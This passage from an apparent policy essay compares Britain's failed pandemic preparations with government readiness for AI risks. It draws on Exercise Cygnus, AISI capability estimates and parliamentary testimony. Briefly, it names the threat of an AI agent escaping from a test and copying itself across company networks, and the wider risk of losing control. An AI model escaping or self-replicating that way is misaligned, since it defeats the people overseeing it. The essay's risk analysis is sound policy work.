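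The best argument for the comparison is that Britain's preparations failed even though it had precedents, scientists and a national health service, and came second in a 2019 international ranking of health security. They failed because work was left unfinished, questions were not asked and responsibility was unclear. A government can have these problems whether or not it knows how likely a disaster is, and one with fewer specialists and no precedents has more reason to worry about them.

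The precedents even did some harm. Swine flu was mild, which made ministers complacent, and planners based their figure of 200 deaths on SARS, which had been contained. An official who based the worst case for AI on the breaches of 2026 would be reasoning in the same way.

Both dangers can also grow faster than the committees monitoring them can respond. Suzanne Raine, the former head of Britain's terrorism analysis centre, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that officials would schedule a discussion at the National Security Council two or three months ahead, and then another crisis would cut the meeting short. An outbreak that doubled every three days would grow about a millionfold in two months if nothing slowed it.

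AI capability grows far more slowly than that. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Even so, a quantity doubling at that rate would have grown about 30-fold between Cygnus and January 2020, while the board was working through the exercise's 22 lessons. An escaped AI agent that copied itself could spread much faster than AI capability grows.

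Brookings objects that exponential growth in a finite system cannot last, and that it may not continue in AI even in the near future. The first point is true, but a virus can kill a great many people before it runs out of people to infect. Brookings based the second point partly on signs in 2025 that progress was slowing, and those signs are now out of date.

To prepare for a pandemic or for the risks of AI, a government has to spend money before voters can see any harm. Britain's health research institute, which spends more than £1 billion a year, committed about £3.8 million in total between 2009 and January 2020 to studies that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic began. Spending so little looked sensible in each of those years. David Omand, the former security coordinator, told the same parliamentary committee that officials always set long-range thinking aside "when real life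 takes over".

In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the British government to give less weight to an event's likelihood and to set priorities by its impact and the country's ability to deal with it. This suits AI well, since nobody can calculate the chance of losing control. But if planners took the approach too far, they could justify spending on any imaginable catastrophe, so they would still need a believable account of how the event could happen. They have one for an AI agent that escapes from a test and copies itself across company networks, but for a superintelligence the account depends on assumptions that experts still dispute.
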